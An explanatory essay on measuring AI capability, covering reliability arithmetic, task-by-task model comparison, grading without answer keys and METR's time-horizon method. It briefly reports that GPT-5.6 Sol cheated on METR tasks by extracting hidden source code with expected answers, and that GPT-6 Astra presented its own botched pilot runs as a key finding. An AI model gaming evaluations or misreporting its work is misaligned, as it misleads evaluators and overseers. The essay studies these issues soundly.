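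Reliability matters when a system has to do a job repeatedly and nobody will catch its mistakes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all succeed is *p*ᵏ. A system that closes a month's accounts correctly 90% of the time therefore has only a 28% chance of completing a year without an error. To have a 90% chance of an error-free year, it would need to be right about 99.1% of the time each month.

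Putting the observed success rate into *p*ᵏ gives an answer that is too high on average when there are only a few attempts. Kirgis and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If a system passes 8 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only passes, so the estimate is 22%, compared with 33% from 0.8⁵.

McFadyen and colleagues use a standard between the two, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This excludes most lucky successes. The standard suits a study of progress, but it is too strict for someone worried about misuse, because a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten would meet it only about 8% of the time.

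### Comparing two models

To compare two models fairly, testers need to give them the same tasks under comparable conditions. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. Matching is difficult when a scaffold suits one model better than the other. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

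Models with equal scores can solve very different sets of tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on Senior SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, with 33 tasks each (34.7%). Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, while 55 were solved by at least one, which means that 24 were solved by exactly one model. Some of this difference is luck, since one model run twice wouldn't solve exactly the same tasks. Running each model several times would show how much.

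Giving both models the same tasks also makes a real difference between them easier to detect. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. If they took different tasks of similar difficulty, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Suppose instead that they took the same tasks and got the same result on 86 of them, while A alone passed 12 and B alone passed 2. If the models were equally good, each of those 14 tasks would be as likely to go to A as to B, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time.

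Comparing task by task also shows what a new model has got worse at. In AISI's tests, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A bookkeeping firm might find that a new model has the same total score as the old one because it now gets the tax return right but makes mistakes copying invoices. The firm could then use the new model for the tax return and keep the old one for the invoices.

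## Grading work that has no answer key

To compare two models task by task, a tester has to tell a pass from a failure. A program can grade a bank reconciliation by checking whether the balances agree. But a lot of professional work can't be graded this way, such as a letter to a customer who disputes a bill, a plan for a research project, or a chart that readers have to understand quickly.

### Why tests favour tasks a computer can score

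Automatic scoring takes little labor and gives the same result every time. A tester who runs six models five times each on 500 tasks has 15,000 answers to grade. At ten minutes per answer, a person would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. People who build benchmarks therefore tend to choose tasks that a program can grade by matching a number or running tests.

Models also tend to be strongest on tasks that can be checked automatically, because developers train them with the same kind of check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that such training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A high average on easily scored tasks can therefore make AI look more capable at other work than it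 is.

METR's recent evaluations of Anthropic's models show the same split. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

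### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good field for measuring the difference because a program and a person can grade the same work. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed such fixes. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in the benchmark.

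The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, covering 95 bugs, without being told who or what had written each one. The fixes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68% of those. Because they rejected so much work that was evidently good enough, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%.

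After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. They rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a fix as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still about half of their scores on the automated tests.

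The comparison with people is unequal because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR says that better prompting might solve many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The finding that tests are more lenient than maintainers probably still holds, but "half" is an outdated negative result until someone repeats the study with current models. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but when METR kept only the models that had led the field on release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error.

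Automated tests can also reject good work. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 bugs and found one where the tests had rejected a valid fix, but with so few bugs, the true rate could be as high as 16%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. This is compatible with METR's much lower figure, because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely and a faulty test rejects only some correct solutions. But if the tests wrongly rejected more fixes than METR assumed, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

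### Four ways to grade without an answer key

| Method | How it works | Likely bias | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading against a written standard | An expert marks the work against criteria set in advance | Gives credit for meeting easy criteria, and can pass work that meets them all and is still poor | Have two experts grade the same sample separately |
| Blind comparison with human work | A judge sees both pieces without labels and picks the better one | Judges may recognise AI's style or reward polish over accuracy, and the result depends on how good the human work is | Ask judges to guess the source, and check the facts separately |
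| Acceptance by the people who would use it | They decide whether to use the work as it stands | Standards vary from person to person, and some errors appear only later | Submit human work on the same terms |
| Grading by another model | A model applies the criteria | It may favour AI work over better human work and miss the same errors as the model under test | Compare its grades with an expert's, on human work as well as AI work |

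Testers can combine these methods. The Remote Labor Index, for example, relies on both comparison with human work and likely acceptance by a client.

Grading by a model is the only one of the four methods that costs about as little as automatic scoring, so testers will be tempted to use it for everything. Its bias is a serious problem when testers want to know whether AI has caught up with people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which models preferred their own output to better human work. Grades from a model with that preference would show AI reaching the human standard before it had. The risk is smaller when the grader checks a plain fact, such as whether a letter gives the right due date, because a person can quickly check a sample of the grades.

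The bookkeeping firm could grade AI's letters to late-paying customers by taking ten letters the bookkeeper sent last year and having AI write one for each of the same cases. Someone removes the names and shuffles all twenty, and the owner says which ones are fit to send. If the owner would send six of the AI's letters and only seven of the bookkeeper's, the AI did almost as well as the bookkeeper. Someone should check the figures separately, because the owner may not notice a wrong amount in a well-written letter.

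### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results against criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

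In November Epoch published results for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, again graded by hand. Hong reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so someone comparing their index scores would not have expected this difference.

The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks because it comes from so few tasks. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's 11, nearly all of the gap could come from three tasks on which GPT-6.2 Astra trailed by 60 points. A firm whose work resembled the other eight would then see hardly any difference between the models.

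A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every October output or sent it back for revision, and that the models may have earned their points on the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can earn points for its structure, charts and clear writing even though its main conclusion is wrong.

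The models' weaknesses in the November round were also mostly in judgement. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Whether AI "can do" that task therefore depends on whether it is held to a contractor's standard or an employee's.

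Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard on any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is sensible if the aim is to track progress on the rest. But AI will keep failing every task in a test that drops each one once AI can do it, however much of the original job AI has taken over.

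### METR's judgement tasks

METR has added hard-to-score tasks to its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on the hard-to-score ones. Two of the hard-to-score tasks involve judgement that AI researchers need. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers grade the design. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments, and models did worse at this than people.

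Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These reports are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would want to use. The grades deserve more weight because they are in METR's own words, while the claim that no design was useful is a paraphrase of another outlet's paraphrase. Going by the grades, models have gone from clearly inadequate to roughly adequate at designing evaluations within a year, but there is little sign yet that they are good at it.

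The result on philosophical arguments is another reason to be cautious about using models as graders. If a model is worse than people at telling a strong argument from a weak one, it is a poor judge of essays, strategy papers or research proposals, where the quality of the argument matters most.

Neither result is good evidence of a lasting limit. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that ability on hard-to-grade tasks may build up for some time before it makes models noticeably more useful, and then seem to appear suddenly. If a single bad step ruins a research plan, a model that gets four of the five steps right may be no more useful than one that gets two right. The post recommends tracking partial progress, which is the best argument for scores like Epoch's 65%, as long as the tester also reports how many tasks the model passed outright.

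### OpenAI's figures from inside the company

A company that builds AI can also count how often its own agents finish the work its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for inference (running a trained model for its users). If researchers gave the same agents only these two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52% with an even split and 68% with four monitoring tasks for every coding task. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from changes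 in the tasks researchers hand over. These changes could also hide some improvement, if researchers gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that tight budgets are not the main reason for the agents' failures.

These figures are valuable because they come from real tasks that nobody chose for being easy to score, but they are harder to interpret than benchmark results because definitions of success can vary between reports. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The September report also counted tasks in which people had stepped in. More than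 half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed such help, so the report's success rates are not directly comparable with October's 46%.

### Do these figures contradict the benchmarks?

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from METR's graph of time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the graph the best benchmark available for that purpose, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compares such extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google.

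Naam uses time horizons at 80% success, meaning the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. He estimates the horizon that METR's tests would give for the models OpenAI and Google staff were using, based on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the same method gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

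Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. His explanation is that benchmarks consist of clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messy. The maintainers' reviews and Epoch's test support this explanation. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, although people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

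But the ratios don't compare the same quantities. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a general index, not a measurement. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, but at 50% success, and a model's horizon at 80% must be shorter than at 50%. So Naam's estimate is probably higher than METR's own tests would support, and part of the gap comes from faulty extrapolation. The difference between the ratios of 33 and 133 also seems to come largely from switching from the models the staff used to the best available anywhere.

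Success also means different things in the two settings. METR's tasks come with full instructions and fixed scoring, whereas a researcher may give an agent two lines of instructions and expect to answer a question later. An agent that needs that answer hasn't finished the task unaided, even if a new colleague would have asked the same question.

The best reply to Naam is that some tasks were impossible as written, for example because a file was missing or the idea behind the experiment was wrong. Naam lists this among critics' objections, along with doubts about using Epoch's index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Impossible tasks have little effect on a 50% horizon but can badly distort an 80% one. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent that completes 95% of the others succeeds at 81% overall. Its 80% horizon is then roughly the length at which it starts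 to fail more than one in twenty of the possible tasks. That could be only minutes, even for an agent that often completes a full day's work. If 20% are impossible, no agent or person can do better than 80% at any length.

Professional programmers might not meet an 80% standard either, even on small jobs. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of human-written fixes that their own projects had already accepted, and those fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. An internal success rate for agents is hard to interpret without a figure for people working under the same conditions.

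A comparison at 50% success avoids much of this problem. If success at OpenAI falls with task length along the S-shaped curve that METR uses, from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours, it would cross 50% at a little over two hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is about twelve times as long. This calculation is rough, and METR's figure is for the best public model, which OpenAI's staff may not use. A twelvefold gap would still matter a great deal to anyone forecasting from the benchmark. Naam is therefore probably right that the extrapolations overstate what AI does unaided in real work, though by much less than his headline ratios suggest.

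The claim about slow growth looks weaker. If the curve kept its shape, a rise from 23% to 46% between March and October would mean that OpenAI's internal horizon was doubling in less than three months, at least as fast as the trend in METR's tests. Naam's slower figure is for 80% success, where impossible tasks would hold the number down however much the agents improved. Neither estimate allows for changes in the work that researchers gave the agents.

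OpenAI could resolve much of this dispute by giving a random sample of the same requests to researchers who hadn't written them and who would work without help. If those researchers completed 95% of the two-to-four-hour requests, the agents' 46% would mean that the agents were far less capable than the researchers. If the researchers completed 60%, the agents would be much closer to the human standard than 46% suggests.

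## Measuring the boundary by how long tasks take people

METR already compares people and AI agents on the same tasks, though it writes the tasks itself. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, and expresses each model's ability as a time horizon. A two-hour horizon at 50%, for example, means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

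### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful participants' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of the test have estimated lengths.

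METR then runs the model six to eight times on each task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a failure. From these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success *p* on a task of any length:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

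Some tasks are closely related, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times as much.

The curve is a convenient description, but it doesn't explain why long tasks are hard. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve to mathematical programming problems, and then fitted one in which success decays exponentially with the time a person needs. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

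### A worked example with GPT-5

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points are enough to draw the whole curve of success rate against task length.

An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The odds fall from 4 at 25 minutes to 1 at 137 minutes, which is 2.45 doublings of task length. The slope β is therefore 1.386 divided by 2.45, or about 0.565, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than a 137-minute task, so the odds fall from 1 to about 0.36, which is a 26% chance.

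| Time the task takes people | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve falls slowly, so a model with a horizon of just over two hours still completes some tasks that would take a person a full working day and fails some very short ones. By the same formula, GPT-5's horizon at 99% success would be about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

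The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work by itself, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, since many people could share them out. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a recent hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

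### Horizons from March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tested 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it more than tripled each year.

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It also removed or corrected tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models hadn't changed, so these revisions give some idea of how much a horizon depends on the tasks.

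| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All the rows except the last show METR's January figures. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 was published after the correction, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

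The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model passed most of the long tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model often fails. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. If a resample omits several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve hardly drops at the long end and crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

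By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June it had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating, and that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

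The November update added harder tasks. Some should take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America. The figure of up to 27 hours for the best public models comes from the new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The seven-month doubling time is an average that goes back to 2019, so the difference between it and the 3.6-month figure doesn't show that progress doubled in speed during 2026. In January METR had already found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023, and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, dates the change of pace to about 2024. Any report of a doubling time should therefore give the start date of the period it covers.

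### Too few long tasks

METR regards its choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5–10%.

Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning engineering problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised these problems, so the passes are probably genuine. But if a few problems can move a result by 40%, a difference of two or three hours between recent models is very weak evidence about which is better.

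The shape of the fitted curve also matters more when there are few long tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it fell to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

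METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and most of them lowered the 50% horizon. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model and put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. These differences are well within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The published intervals are wide enough to reflect this uncertainty, but news reports and social media posts tend to repeat only the central estimate.

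More attempts at the same tasks would help little. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. After a few runs, another one adds little to what METR already knows. A new long task is much more informative, but it is expensive because somebody has to spend days doing it.

### Errors in the human times

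People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four, but its intervals don't include this error.

The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter on average than their labels, because some may rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them. METR's rough correction for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

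Other biases could instead make METR's times too short. METR pays a bonus for finishing a task faster than everyone else, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR itself describes this as pushing its times towards a lower bound. METR also ignores the times of people who gave up or got the task wrong. If those people would have needed longer, the average of the successful times understates how long the task takes a typical professional.

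*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November re-analysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), estimated how these uncertainties affect the results. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

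The doubling time holds up so well because an error that affects all task lengths by the same proportion doesn't change it. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. This can't be tested with the public data, but if it's true, horizons have grown faster than METR's graph shows.

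The doubling time is therefore the better-supported result. The horizon of any one recent model could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Tidy tasks, and training for the test

METR rates its tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task has 3.2 of these factors and none has more than eight. METR accepts the criticism that its tasks are less messy than real work. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

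METR defends the trend rather than the level. It reported in its announcement of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that the results were not especially sensitive to which tasks it included. The horizon on SWE-bench Verified grew even faster, doubling in under three months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for contest mathematics, science questions and software, doubling every two to six months.

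This is good evidence that the trend isn't specific to one set of tasks. It is weaker evidence about messy work, since contest problems and exam questions are at least as tidy as METR's tasks. In some fields the method doesn't work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt with video understanding, where human time poorly predicted whether AI succeeded. The same was true of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

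Developers may also train their models on the kind of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that progress on such tasks may then outpace progress elsewhere. According to one version of this criticism, much of the improvement from 1-hour to 4-hour horizons came from cybersecurity training that helped with tasks of 2 to 4 hours. A commenter in the thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* replied that Claude Opus 4.5 had gained mostly on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, but conceded that there were few tasks to judge by.

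That reply answers the narrow criticism about one group of tasks, but not the broader one. Training on programming in general could raise scores on tasks of every length, even when most of the test tasks are private. The horizon would still be a fair measure of what AI can do in software, because training is a legitimate way to get better at it. But the effect of that training is a problem for anyone who uses the software horizon to judge progress in law or management.

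The same post argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, and that its writer could derive horizons from a model's overall accuracy alone. This is partly right. A model that solves a few more long tasks gets a horizon that is longer by some multiple, so modest gains in accuracy produce large gains in the horizon. But the curve doesn't determine when those gains arrive. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth over time is an observed result. If new models had stopped solving more of the tasks, METR's graph would have gone flat.

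### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed and failed it, using human time and the task's family as additional evidence. Their method allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to be curved where that fit the data better.

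Over most of the range, the average difficulty of tasks for AI rose fairly steadily with the time they take people, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

The bent curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight one. Most of the improvement was in six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o. Some of these models' corrected horizons fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the curves were nearly the same.

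The finding changes little for current systems, because they are far beyond the flat stretch. It matters more for the history, because much of the apparent leap from GPT-4's few minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour was over a range where longer tasks were not much harder. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks that take people a week. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply, and a steep one would make them stall, even if the pace of research didn't change.

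### Scoring models and tasks on one scale

To estimate difficulty separately from human time, Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Psychologists developed it for exams. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d* on the same scale:

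*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one point above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two points above. METR's formula has the same form but uses the logarithm of the time a task takes people as its difficulty.

The method is particularly useful when models have taken different tests. Suppose an older model, A, took only an easy test, a newer one, C, took only a hard test, and a third, B, took both. For simplicity, assume all the questions within a test are equally difficult.

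| | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| Model B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0. Model A got half of that test's questions right, so its ability is also 0. Model B got 88%, which puts it at 2. B got only 27% on the hard test, so that test is one point above B, at 3. Model C got 73% on the hard test, which puts it one point above the test, at 4. A and C never answered the same question, but the method puts C four points ahead of A and predicts what each would have scored on the test it didn't take.

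The Epoch Capabilities Index uses results from many models on dozens of benchmarks to find the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the results. Old benchmarks that every new model passes and new ones that every old model fails can both contribute, as long as enough models in between link them. So the index can cover models released years apart, and models that METR never tested.

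Nguyen and Fithian contrast Epoch AI's index with METR's approach. METR measures ability by how long tasks take people, which most people can picture, but it can only use tasks for which that time is known. Epoch AI's index can use almost any benchmark, but its scores mean little by themselves. A single number also hides unevenness, such as the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work.

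When Nguyen and Fithian converted their ability scores to minutes with a simple rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR's figures may in effect be ability scores expressed in minutes. That wouldn't make the figures less useful for comparing models' strength, but using them to decide how long a task to hand over calls for more care, especially with the older models.

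### Does any scale have equal units?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. People need such units, Lewis argues, whenever they claim that a model was "a big leap" or that progress is speeding up. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better. Lewis also points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would transform the world, while later gains in the success rate would matter much less.

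In the example with three models, ability rises by two points from A to B and by two more from B to C, so progress looks steady. But the gains look like a slowdown on the easy test (38 percentage points, then 10) and an acceleration on the hard test (22, then 46). The two steps are equal on the ability scale because of the formula behind it. Someone could stretch the scale unevenly, change the formula to match, and fit the same results equally well.

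Time horizons have a real unit but have the same problem, because progress can validly be counted in either hours or doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 57 minutes longer than GPT-4's, and Opus 4.6's was nearly seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's. The later increase was seven times as large in hours, but the earlier one was more than three times as large in doublings.

Such choices affect important claims. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is that the models gained points on the Epoch Capabilities Index about twice as quickly. This means their capability grew twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents as much capability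 as a point lower down.

The measures are still useful even though Lewis's objection is correct. Choosing between two models requires only their order, and a firm deciding whether to hand over day-long programming jobs can use a horizon in hours without knowing whether the hours are equal steps in ability. Claims about the speed of progress can also be justified if they hold on several scales that have little in common. If the time horizon, the index and the share of freelance projects completed all rose faster after a certain date, an acceleration would be a better explanation than a quirk of one scale, though nobody could measure its size with a single number.

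## Replacing tests that current systems pass

METR had to add longer tasks in November because the best models were solving most of its existing long tasks. Most benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which the best models all score near the top and their scores can no longer be used to distinguish them.

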